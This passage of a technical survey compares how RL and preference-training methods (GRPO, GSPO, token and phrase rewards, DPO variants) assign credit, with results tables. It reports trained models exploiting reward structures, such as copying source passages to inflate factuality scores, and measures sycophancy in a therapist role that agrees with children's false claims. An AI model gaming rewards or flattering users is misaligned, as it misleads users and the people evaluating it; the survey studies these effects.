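Two other papers support parts of the length argument. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with response averaging, its wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. This fits the prediction, though the pattern could also arise because hard questions lead to longer attempts. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traces much of the effect to training on wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on right answers alone.

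The same arithmetic can encourage a model to leave things out. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, and response averaging gave their tokens extra weight. The paper argues that this pushes the model towards listing fewer objects, and uses Dr. GRPO's constant divisor to remove this bias.

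### What GSPO changes

The correction for samples from an older version of the model is the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. If the ratios in a four-token response with a positive advantage are 1.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the upper limit is 1.28, GRPO leaves the first token out of its update and keeps the other three. GSPO applies the geometric mean of the ratios, here 1.07, to the whole response. If the mean is over the limit, GSPO leaves out every token.

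Taking this mean requires dividing by length, so GSPO keeps GRPO's length bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is stronger in GSPO. In GRPO, the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, which limits the effect on length. GSPO excludes a much larger share of tokens, which presumably upsets that balance.

### Comparisons of the averaging rules

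Token averaging gives the wrong answers in the table above three times the total weight of the right ones because they are longer. *EviRover* (2026), a study of agents, adds that a few very long runs can dominate an update. By a standard measure, one divided by the sum of the squared shares of total weight, the four responses above count as only 2.8 equally weighted ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends response averaging because it considers token averaging to reward length regardless of correctness. The formulas don't support that reason, since the longest wrong answer in the table gets the largest total penalty.

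Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, compared the rules with everything else held fixed. They also tested a compromise that averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights each side by its number of responses. In the example, it would give each right token +0.001 and each wrong token −0.00033, so the two sides balance. The results below are average accuracies over six benchmarks, at the best point in training and at the end:

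| Model and training set | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

The averaging rules reach peak accuracies within about a point of each other. They differ most clearly in how much accuracy falls afterwards, and the smaller model lost the most with token averaging. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of its answers. These varied less overall than the 7-billion-parameter model's, so response averaging did little harm, but the difference in length between right and wrong answers was larger. The 7-billion-parameter model peaked higher with token averaging, though by the end token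 and response averaging had each done better on one training set. The balanced rule finished first in three of the four comparisons, by as little as 0.3 points.

The policy-gradient formula doesn't divide by length, so Dr. GRPO follows it most closely. Token averaging keeps the same relative weights within a group. The extra weight on long wrong answers is therefore part of the exact formula. It may still cause trouble in practice, because each update uses a small sample and one unbalanced batch can change the model a lot.

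### GRPO as a hidden process reward model

GRPO gives each response one advantage, so if three responses begin with the same words, those words get three updates, one from each response. Sullivan and Koller prove that the combined effect is the same as scoring the shared opening separately, with the average reward of the responses that contain it. GRPO therefore acts as a process reward model whose steps end wherever responses diverge.

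In one example, six responses score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1, and the last three share an opening. Those three average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation gives the opening an advantage of −0.22. Training applies this penalty in each of the three responses, making the opening less likely even though it led to the best response in the group.

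The proof assumes token averaging and a single update per batch. With response averaging, a shared opening would count less in a long response than in a short one, so its score would no longer be a simple average.

While training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, Sullivan and Koller checked how often responses shared an opening. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no shared openings, and none of 1,100 groups of 36 did. Sharing an opening is easy, since two responses that both begin with "First" count. The share of text in common openings rose during training. But after responses diverge, each token gets only the score of its own response, so a mistake in the middle of a unique solution is not penalized separately. The hidden step scores contain no information beyond the final rewards, and with six responses, many are averages of two or three results.

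Sullivan and Koller regard the repeated updates as a flaw and divide each token's update by the number of responses that share it. The policy-gradient formula doesn't include this division, because an opening that the model writes more often should carry more weight. The change still helped in three of four comparisons. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. The model scored 51.8% before training, so ordinary GRPO without the penalty had made it worse, and nearly half of the gain in that comparison came from avoiding this drop.

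## Whole responses, sentences, phrases and tokens compared in RLHF

A fair test of a smaller feedback unit keeps the training goal the same. Wu and colleagues did this for toxic text with telescoping rewards, where the rewards for individual sentences add up to the reward for the whole response. GPT-2 large, a small early language model, continued web text that tends to provoke toxic language, and the same detector scored the continuation either once at the end or after every sentence.

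| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

Toxicity is the worst score among each prompt's four continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so a rise suggests less fluent writing. The last column falls when the text is repetitive.

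Faster learning from finer-grained feedback could explain the lower toxicity but not the difference in perplexity. If the response-level run had only learned more slowly, its writing would also have changed less, but it removed about half as much toxicity and lost more fluency. Perhaps a single score for the whole text also changed harmless wording. The experiment provides little evidence about long answers because its 48-token limit left room for only two or three sentences.

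### Three kinds of error, three units

In Wu and colleagues' second experiment, a T5-large model used supplied passages to answer ambiguous factual questions in several sentences. Three reward models scored the answers. The first gave each clause +1 or −1 for relevance, which also covered repetition and incoherence. The second gave each sentence +1 or −1 for factuality, and the third scored the whole response for completeness. The training reward was the sum of these scores, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. For comparison, the annotators who labelled the data for these reward models also chose between pairs of whole answers, and a conventional reward model learned from their choices.

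Human raters checked answers to 200 test questions and found fewer factual errors, and less irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, with the three reward models than with the conventional one. Conventional training had reduced factual errors but increased the other problems. On completeness, the raters preferred the answers from the three-model run in 19.5% of cases and the conventional ones in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The gap in overall quality was smaller, at 30.5% against 24.5% (61 answers to 49), and could easily be due to chance.

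Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time. The reward models themselves supplied the scores below:

| Reward models in training | Clauses without errors | Sentences without errors | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
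| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality model, it tended to answer without using the passages and made up far more.

The scores explain the copying. At the 77.1% rate in the table, an average sentence earns 0.5 × (0.771 − 0.229) = +0.27 for factuality, so a longer answer scores higher. The relevance model would have removed this advantage. With only 24.9% of clauses free of errors, each clause would have lowered the score by an average of 0.3 × (0.751 − 0.249) = 0.15, and two clauses would have cancelled the gain from a sentence. Wu and colleagues also reduced the average answer length from 110 to 75 without changing any unit of feedback, by raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4.

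Each kind of error in this experiment has its own unit, so the unit never varies independently. The conventional run also differs in what people judged and in how well its reward model learned to predict their choices. It matched the annotators only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model also compares whole responses but reached 70.9%, so asking a narrower question helped even at that unit. A cleaner test would keep all three reward models and give their combined score at the end of the response.

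### The same preferences at four sizes

Yin and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same human preferences between whole responses, but each model scored segments of a different size. They then used PPO to train language models on those scores. The language models were Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), a version of Phi-3.1-mini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and a similar version of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters).

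Two benchmarks use another language model as a judge to compare the trained models' answers with those of a reference model. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500 harder ones. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate.

| Starting model | Unit of reward | AlpacaEval wins | Length-controlled | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard wins | Tokens per answer |
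|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | No training | 14.4% | 18.9% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 490 |
| | Response | 29.1% | 27.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 623 |
| | "Sentence" | 32.9% | 25.6% | 2,626 | 32.8% | 671 |
| | Phrase | 34.5% | 31.1% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 |
| | Token | 26.5% | 27.8% | 1,940 | 27.2% | 533 |
| Phi-3.1-mini | No training | 10.2% | 14.9% | 1,271 | 14.5% | 476 |
| | Response | 14.8% | 19.4% | 1,542 | 19.5% | 524 |
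| | Phrase | 23.9% | 26.2% | 1,795 | 28.5% | 585 |
| | Token | 19.3% | 22.5% | 1,687 | 23.2% | 525 |
| Llama 3 8B | No training | 9.5% | 16.3% | 1,221 | 10.4% | 469 |
| | Response | 21.0% | 21.2% | 2,218 | 18.7% | 513 |
| | Phrase | 28.6% | 25.1% | 2,264 | 30.4% | 616 |
| | Token | 20.9% | 23.8% | 1,744 | 26.0% | 622 |

The model trained with phrase rewards had the highest win rates throughout. The model trained with "sentence" rewards beat the one trained with whole-response rewards on the standard AlpacaEval score, but fell behind it once the benchmark corrected for length. Its answers were 21% longer, which probably explains its higher uncorrected score.

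The splitter also cuts at commas, colons and semicolons, so those "sentences" can be shorter than real ones. Phrases, which start where the next token is hard to predict, averaged 10 to 22 tokens at the settings that worked well, about as long as the text between two punctuation marks. (The paper also gives this average as three to seven words, which would be shorter.) The two runs may therefore differ more in where the cuts fall than in how long the pieces are.

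Token rewards had no consistent effect on answer length. Compared with response rewards, they shortened AlpacaEval answers by 10% for Phi-3-mini and 21% for Llama 3, but lengthened them by 9% for Phi-3.1-mini. On Arena-Hard, however, Llama 3's answers were 21% longer with token rewards.

### What else changed the results

PPO is sensitive to the scale of its rewards, so developers usually subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. If each response gets one reward, subtracting a mean lowers every response's reward equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. But when each phrase gets its own reward, the mean is subtracted once per phrase, so the choice of mean affects how the total reward changes with length. For example, subtracting 0.5 from each phrase's reward lowers the total by 10 points for a response of 20 phrases and by 20 points for a response of 40.

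Yin and colleagues let the mean and standard deviation vary with the phrase's position. They fit both as straight-line functions of log(p), where p is the fraction of the response's phrases reached so far. They also tried simpler normalisers and other ways of paying the rewards, all with Phi-3-mini:

| Version | Length-controlled wins | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 31.1% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
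| No normalisation | 19.6% | 2,446 | 29.9% |
| One mean and deviation for all phrases | 17.3% | 2,420 | 31.3% |
| Mean and deviation of final phrases | 20.3% | 2,551 | 29.2% |
| Phrase score on a single token | 26.0% | 2,666 | 39.1% |
| Phrase score repeated on every token | 26.3% | 1,795 | 23.0% |
| Phrase model, one reward per response | 27.2% | 2,079 | 30.9% |
| Response model, one reward per phrase | 14.4% | 691 | 11.1% |

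The simpler normalisers lowered scores on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 11 to 14 points, while the largest gap between units for the same starting model was 5.5 points. On Arena-Hard, the normaliser mattered somewhat less than the unit, with gaps of up to 4.8 points between normalisers and 6.8 points between units. With any of the simpler normalisers, phrase rewards would have scored lower than response rewards on length-controlled AlpacaEval and at best equalled them on Arena-Hard.

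The way a phrase's score is assigned to its tokens also affected the answers. The main method splits the score evenly among them. Putting the whole score on one token keeps the total the same, but produced answers that were 18% longer and did better on Arena-Hard than the main method's. Repeating the full score on every token multiplies the total by the phrase's length, and produced much shorter answers. Yin and colleagues found that long responses in training typically contained a few phrases with very negative scores. They suggest that repeating these penalties on every token exaggerates them, while putting each one on a single token dilutes them.

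The worst result came from using a reward model trained on whole responses to score phrases. The language model's answers shrank to 691 characters, less than half their length before training, and won less often than its answers from before training. The reward model was trained only on complete answers, so it probably gives low scores to text that breaks off partway. If every phrase adds another low score, the language model gets the most reward by stopping early.

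The opposite combination averaged the phrase model's scores into a single reward for the whole response. The result was almost identical to ordinary response-level training (27.2% against 27.1%), so training the reward model on phrases made no visible difference by itself. Giving each phrase its own reward added 3.9 points. The timing of the rewards may not explain all of this gain, because the objective also changed from the average of the phrase scores to their sum.

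Phi-3-mini's math scores also changed, although the training prompts were general instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 81.6% before training and 77.8% after training with response rewards. It scored 84.1% with "sentence" rewards, 86.7% with phrase rewards and 87.3% with token rewards. The score also fell, to 78.6%, when the phrase model was used to give one reward per response. As in the toxicity experiment, a single reward per response seems to have done more damage to unrelated abilities.

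### Dividing one score between sentences and tokens

In that study, each size of feedback unit needed its own reward model. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing up the score from one fixed reward model. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

To decide what a sentence contributed, the method deletes one word from it and scores the whole response again. It does this up to three times per sentence and records how the score and a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning change. From these changes it estimates how strongly each sentence influences the score. A formula borrowed from bargaining theory then gives every sentence a share, and the shares sum to one. Within each sentence, a small network divides the share among the tokens. If w(t) is a token's resulting weight and A is the advantage of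 the whole response, then:

advantage of token t = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(w(t) / average weight)]

λ sets how much the weights matter, and "clip" limits extreme values. The weights are never negative, so every token's advantage normally has the same sign as A. If a good response contains a false sentence, training still encourages that sentence, though perhaps less than the rest. The weights therefore give much weaker sentence-level feedback than Wu and colleagues' factuality reward, which can penalise one sentence and reward the next.

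Chen and colleagues tested each stage separately. The "sentence only" version divides each sentence's share evenly among its tokens. The "token only" version gives all sentences equal shares, and the network sets the token weights within each sentence. The table shows the average jump in the training objective between measurements and the drift from the starting model, both multiplied by 1,000. "Early" covers the first 1,000 steps and "late" covers steps 5,000 to 6,000.

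| Credit | Jumps, early | Jumps, late | Drift, early | Drift, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 11.3 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Sentence only | 1.3 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Token only | 6.2 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Sentence and token | 1.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 |

At first, token-only training fluctuated more than sentence-only training but less than ordinary RLHF. The figures are very uncertain. Over three runs, the early result was 6.2 ± 23.4 for tokens and 1.3 ± 22.0 for sentences. In stress tests where Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate to about three times its usual value, the token-only model also drifted fastest in the first 500 updates, and its rewards fluctuated more.

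The proposed explanation is that the reward model imperfectly predicts people's preferences, which concern whole responses, and that dividing its score into very small pieces amplifies the errors. Training the token network beforehand did not make the combined method more stable, which suggests that the network's random starting weights were not the cause.

Much of the instability that Chen and colleagues attribute to token credit may come from giving each sentence an equal share of the credit, which overweights short sentences. If a response has one sentence of 5 tokens and another of 15, and each gets half the credit, a token in the short sentence carries three times the weight of a token in the long one. When Chen and colleagues made the shares proportional to sentence length and kept the token network, the early jumps fell from 6.2 to 2.3.

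Less stable training did not clearly produce worse answers. Against ordinary RLHF, the token-only model won 51.4% of comparisons and lost 38.8%, while the sentence-only model won 48.5% and lost 39.1%. The combined model beat both in direct comparisons, but two automatic judges disagreed about which was the weaker opponent:

| Judge | Combined against sentence only | Combined against token only |
|---|---|---|
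| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% won, 35.4% lost | 48.6% won, 41.6% lost |
| A larger reward model | 49.5% won, 44.6% lost | 52.2% won, 43.5% lost |

The combined method took 82% longer per training step than ordinary RLHF, mostly because of the repeated scoring.

### Earlier token methods and a sentence reward model

Work in 2024 mostly tried to make feedback finer. Two methods, FIGA and RLMEC, asked a strong language model to correct a response with as few edits as possible, and used the edited places as token-level feedback. MA-RLHF, from the same year, instead changed the size of each decision. Chen and colleagues describe it as grouping tokens into larger actions, so that credit passes through fewer steps. In a 300-token response with groups of five, a reward at the end is 60 actions from the start instead of 300. Chen and colleagues consider the predefined groups too coarse to follow meaning closely.

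*TLCR* (2024) extended the editing idea. GPT-4 receives a rejected response and the preferred one, and edits the rejected response as little as possible. If it changed "1899" to "1889" in the Eiffel Tower answer, the removed tokens would count as bad, their replacements as good and all other tokens as neutral. A classifier learns from these labels, and each new token's reward is twice its estimated probability of being good, minus one, so rewards range from −1 to +1.

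On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 5.04 with this method and 4.68 with ordinary response-level PPO. Rounding the method's rewards to −1, 0 or +1 lowered its score to 4.89. Training a response-level reward model on the edited responses gave only 4.21, so GPT-4's edits alone did not produce the improvement. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback unit, though, because the token labels show exactly where two nearly identical texts differ, while the response-level labels show only which text is better.

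Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, train a sentence-level reward model on preferences between whole responses. The model scores the text up to the end of each sentence, and a sentence's reward is the change in that score. If every sentence had equal weight, the intermediate scores would cancel when the rewards were added, leaving an ordinary response-level model, so the model also learns a weight for each sentence.

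The resulting reward model was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a response-level one at picking the better of two answers on RewardBench. They then used it to train a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, and compared the answers with those from four other versions. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers to AlpacaEval's prompts:

| Opponent of the sentence-level version | Wins | Length-controlled wins |
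|---|---|---|
| Response model, one reward per response | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token model, one reward per token | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence model, one reward per response | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Response model, one reward per sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |

Most of the sentence-level version's advantage over ordinary response-level training disappears after controlling for length, so its answers were probably longer. Its advantage over token rewards grows under the same control, which suggests that the token version wrote the longest answers of the three. This fits Qiu and colleagues' sample answers, which include a rambling one about Christmas traditions from the token version.

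The last row resembles Yin and colleagues' failed combination, except that the reward for each sentence was the change in the response model's score instead of the score itself. These changes add up to the usual response reward, so the goal should have been the same as in the first row, yet training went much worse. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the response model's errors on incomplete text, which apparently made the updates too noisy. Without either the score changes or the learned weights, the sentence model did worse than a response-level model.

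### Length, repetition and the remaining confounds

Smaller units don't consistently make answers longer or shorter. When Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, token rewards produced the shortest answers and "sentence" rewards the longest, but they did not report "sentence" rewards for their other two models. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, token rewards apparently produced the longest answers.

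An experiment in *TLCR* suggests that response length depends more on whether extra text is rewarded or penalised than on the unit of feedback. Two training runs both used single tokens as the unit. Responses grew longer in the run with only positive rewards, because an extra token could raise the total reward but never lower it, and became shorter in the run with only negative rewards. The relevance weight in Wu and colleagues' experiment and the normaliser in Yin and colleagues' also change the reward or penalty for extra text, and switching from an average to a sum can do the same.

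There is less evidence on repetition. Yin and colleagues show one response that repeats a sentence about earthquakes. Their phrase model gives the repeats low scores, while their token model still rewards some of the repeated words. They argue that tokens carry too little meaning to judge. But the token classifier in *TLCR* approves the first copy of a list of prime numbers and marks down the later copies. Both token models have the earlier text as input, so the size of the unit doesn't prevent them from detecting repetition. The source of the labels may matter more, because GPT-4's edits can mark a repeated passage directly, while a preference between two responses doesn't identify what was wrong.

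These are single examples. In the toxicity experiment, sentence and response rewards gave almost the same variety, measured by counting distinct word pairs, though the texts were very short. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, responses had less repetition, irrelevance and incoherence with clause feedback than with conventional preferences, but the raters' results combine the three. Wu and colleagues also introduced a reward model specifically for those errors.

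Most of these comparisons change the reward model or the total reward along with the unit:

| Comparison | Same reward model? | Same total reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, scored once or by sentence | Yes | Yes, up to a constant |
| Question answering, one preference score or three error scores | No | No |
| Phi-3 and Llama 3, four units | No | No |
| Phrase model, paid once or by phrase | Yes | No, a mean becomes a sum |
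| Sentence model, paid once or by sentence | Yes | Yes |
| S2T-RLHF, whole response or divided credit | Yes | Nearly, because of clipping |
| Token rewards from edits or ordinary PPO | No | No |

The smaller unit did better in all three comparisons that keep both the same, or nearly the same. Toxicity fell further, sentence-level rewards won 53.4% of length-controlled comparisons against a single reward per response, and both forms of divided credit in S2T-RLHF beat ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues also found that the reward rose faster when it was given by sentence. Since these runs had limited training budgets, they support the view that smaller units reach the same goal faster or with less noise, and a longer response-level run might still catch up. The comparisons provide little evidence about length. The toxicity texts had a fixed length limit, and for sentence-level rewards the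 only evidence is the small drop from 55.8% to 53.4% under length control, which suggests slightly longer answers.

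## Preference pairs at the level of responses, steps and tokens

The unit of feedback in DPO depends on which parts of the preferred and rejected responses count in the loss and how much weight each part gets, because DPO has no separate reward to assign to a sentence or a token.

### The DPO loss as a sum over tokens

The loss starts from the same goal as RLHF, with β as the coefficient of the drift penalty. As Liu and colleagues show in their DPO survey, the best policy for a given reward multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. Solving that equation for the reward gives:

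reward = β × log [P(response) / P₀(response)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability under the starting model. A preference depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. With R for the log-ratio, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [R(preferred) − R(rejected)])

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a probability. Because the tokens' probabilities multiply, R is a sum over tokens:

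R(response) = Σ log [P(token t | prompt and earlier tokens) / P₀(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)]

Writing "margin" for β × [R(preferred) − R(rejected)], each update moves the parameters in this direction:

β × σ(−margin) × [Σ over preferred tokens ∇ log P − Σ over rejected tokens ∇ log P]

This resembles a policy gradient in which every preferred token has the same positive advantage and every rejected token has the same negative one. The factor in front shrinks as the margin grows, but it is the same for every token in a pair.

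### A pair that differs in one number

Suppose the preferred response is "The tower opened in 1889 for a world's fair" and the rejected one has "1899" instead. In this simplified example, each word and number is one token.

The words before the number have identical contexts in both responses, so DPO's increases and decreases to their probability cancel. At the number, DPO raises the probability of "1889" and lowers that of "1899", as intended. After the number the contexts differ, so DPO raises the probability of "for a world's fair" after "1889" and lowers the probability of the same harmless words after "1899".

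These later pushes don't balance. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues note in *GAW-PO* (2026) that the push on the model's output scores has size 2 × (1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. If "for" has probability 0.9 after the right date and 0.7 after the wrong one, the upward push is 0.2 and the downward push is 0.6. The model processes the two contexts with mostly the same parameters, so the downward push can outweigh the upward one in both, making the end of the preferred response less likely. If the two responses differ in wording from the first token, no pushes cancel exactly, and every sound phrase in the rejected response gets the full penalty.

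The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. If the preferred response's log-ratio falls from 0 to −2 while the rejected one's falls from 0 to −6, then with β = 0.1 the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.51. The preferred response is now about seven times less likely than before training.

Several groups reported falling likelihoods of this kind in 2024 and 2025. Arka Pal and colleagues linked the problem to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Noam Razin and colleagues showed that it can reverse the intended effect of training. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. In a simpler case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

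The first remedies kept the whole response as the unit. In DPO-Positive, Pal and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the starting model. Richard Pang and colleagues added ordinary likelihood training on the preferred response. Razin and colleagues filtered out pairs whose two responses had very similar representations inside the model. All three methods guard against making the preferred response less likely, but they don't separate a wrong number in a rejected response from the harmless words around it.

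### The token rewards inside DPO

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that each token's term in the sum, β × log(P/P₀), is a reward for that token. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result by saying that DPO implicitly learns token rewards of this form, which add up to the reward of the response. On this view, DPO already assigns credit to tokens without token labels.

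However, preferences between whole responses determine only each response's total reward. A penalty of 1 on "1899" fits the same preferences as a penalty of 0.5 on "1899" and 0.5 on the next token, whatever it is. The two differ only by potential-based shaping, so they have the same best policy. Under that policy, each token's log-ratio reflects how much the token changes the expected reward of the response. "1899" would therefore get the whole penalty, since the expected reward falls as soon as the model writes it.

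This holds only at the optimum, and only if the model is flexible enough and there are enough pairs to cover the alternatives at each point. During training, every token in a rejected response has the same coefficient, so harmless words regain probability only if other pairs favour them in similar contexts.

In practice, developers often stop training while the loss is still far from its minimum. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 8B, the best settings for DPO barely reduced the loss. Training until the loss stopped falling cut the model's win rate from 41.7% to 30.7% on AlpacaEval and from 30.4% to 17.9% on Arena-Hard. Before any preference training, the model had scored 30.6% and 21.4%. The theory shows that DPO can represent token-level credit, but a typical training run may not assign that credit to the right tokens.

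### Pairs that share a correct opening

*Step-DPO* (2024) makes the reasoning step the unit by changing the pairs. For each wrong solution, it finds the first wrong step, keeps the correct steps before it, and pairs the wrong step with a correct one that continues from the same point. In the cinema example, the shared opening would end with "Two of the three are for children". The rejected step would be "so the total is £6.75", and the preferred one might be "so the total is £4.50 + 2 × £2.25 = £9.00". The loss is the DPO loss with the correct steps moved into the prompt:

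loss = −log σ(β × [R(right step | prompt and earlier steps) − R(wrong step | prompt and earlier steps)])

Step-DPO differs from ordinary DPO in its data. Moving a shared opening into the prompt doesn't change the update, because DPO cancels it anyway. But two independently written solutions may diverge at the first word, and ordinary DPO then penalises every correct step in the wrong one. Step-DPO's pairs diverge only where the error begins, and they leave out everything after the wrong step. The drawback, as Dutulescu and colleagues point out, is that a person or a strong model must locate the error, and the model must generate new continuations from that point.

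The paper reports a gain of nearly 3 points on MATH for models with over 70 billion parameters, after training on about 10,000 pairs for fewer than 500 updates. The gain is measured against the model before this training, so it includes any benefit from the newly generated solutions as well as from the smaller unit of feedback. The pairs also don't directly train the model to recover from a mistake, because none of them continues past one.

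### Sentence masks and sentence labels

A long factual answer may have several unrelated errors, with true statements before and after each one. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore keeps pairs of complete responses but multiplies each token's log-ratio by a mask m, which is 1 or 0 for a whole sentence:

R(response) = Σ m(t) × log [P(token t) / P₀(token t)]

Training uses only the true sentences in the preferred response and only the false ones in the rejected response. If the Eiffel Tower answer were the rejected response, training would penalise only its false first sentence. If it were the preferred response, training would ignore that sentence.

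The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from ANAH, a dataset with sentence-level hallucination labels, and the model's factuality score on the test questions rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 53.4% without this training. On biographies, which were outside the training data, the smaller model's FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. These gains are relative to the model before this training, so they include whatever ordinary DPO would have achieved on the same pairs. FActScore is the share of claims that are true, so leaving out doubtful claims also raises it.

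FactAlign, from 2024, drops the pairs. It builds on KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. With z for an estimate of the model's average drift from the starting model, and λ for a weight that can differ between the two labels, the KTO losses are:

- Good response: λ × [1 − σ(β × (R − z))]
- Bad response: λ × [1 − σ(β × (z − R))]

FactAlign's fine-grained version applies the same formula to each sentence, with the prompt and earlier sentences as context, and adds the result to the response-level loss:

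loss = KTO loss for the response + w × KTO loss for its sentences

When a good response contains a false sentence, Mask-DPO ignores that sentence, while fine-grained KTO penalises it through the sentence term but still encourages it through the response term. Fine-grained KTO also gives each sentence its own σ, so a sentence that the model has already learned to avoid stops affecting the update while the others continue to. FactAlign reported that its models gave more information without becoming less accurate, a claim that Amatya and colleagues later tested independently.

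### Sycophancy and the weight on shared text

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares response-level and token-weighted training on the same pairs and measures sycophancy in the resulting models. The models play a therapist in Chinese-language dialogues with autistic children. If a child says that excavators have wings, the therapist should not agree or offer praise, and if the child changes the subject, the therapist should return to the question. The study counts a reply as sycophantic if it fails in either way.

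Each training pair began with a reply to a child's mistake or evasion, written by a model already fine-tuned on such dialogues. GPT-4.1 then edited the reply as little as possible to remove or introduce sycophancy. An expert removed faulty pairs, leaving 912. TD-DPO reweights tokens only in the rejected reply, doubling the weight of those that differ from the preferred reply and halving the weight of those the two share.

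Lai and colleagues also applied these weights to the preferred reply alone and to both replies, and tried a version that ignores shared text. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. "Net weight" is the weight of shared text in the preferred reply minus its weight in the rejected one.

| Training | Net weight of shared text | Replies without sycophancy | Tokens per reply | Repetition |
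|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 58.2% | 9.5 | 1.0% |
| DPO | 1 − 1 = 0 | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.1% |
| Weights on preferred reply | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 80.8% | 17.2 | 5.3% |
| Weights on both replies | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 90.1% | 11.0 | 1.4% |
| Weights on rejected reply (TD-DPO) | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.3% |
| Shared text ignored in both | 0 − 0 = 0 | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.5% |

Repetition is the rate of repeated four-token sequences. TD-DPO's lead over DPO is ten replies across the 182 test dialogues. A human expert found a similar gap (92.9% against 87.9%), but the gap was much smaller with another automatic judge, DeepSeek-V4 (90.7% against 89.0%). With the two other starting models, the lead was 9 to 10 points when GPT-4.1 judged.

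The side effects differ more clearly. DPO nearly doubled the length of replies, and some replies repeated the same text many times, such as the question "What type of machine is it?" Lai and colleagues found that DPO made the model less likely to stop where a good reply ends. It also changed the probabilities of shared tokens more than TD-DPO did, while the two methods changed the probabilities of differing tokens about equally.

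They conclude that training should concentrate on the differing tokens and keep a little weight on the rest as an anchor. But some of TD-DPO's advantage may come from making the harmless shared text more likely, instead of from locating the sycophancy. When shared text has the same context in both replies, its net weight determines whether training makes it more or less likely. TD-DPO makes it more likely, which amounts to some ordinary fine-tuning on good replies, much like the remedy Pang and colleagues proposed in 2024. Weighting only the preferred reply makes shared text less likely, and that version did worst. Among the three versions with weights of 2 and 0.5, the results follow the net weight exactly.

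A response-level method can also avoid the repetition. SimPO, which divides each response's log-probability by its length and doesn't use a starting model for comparison, produced replies of 7.9 tokens with 0.4% repetition. However, only 77.5% of those replies were free of sycophancy.

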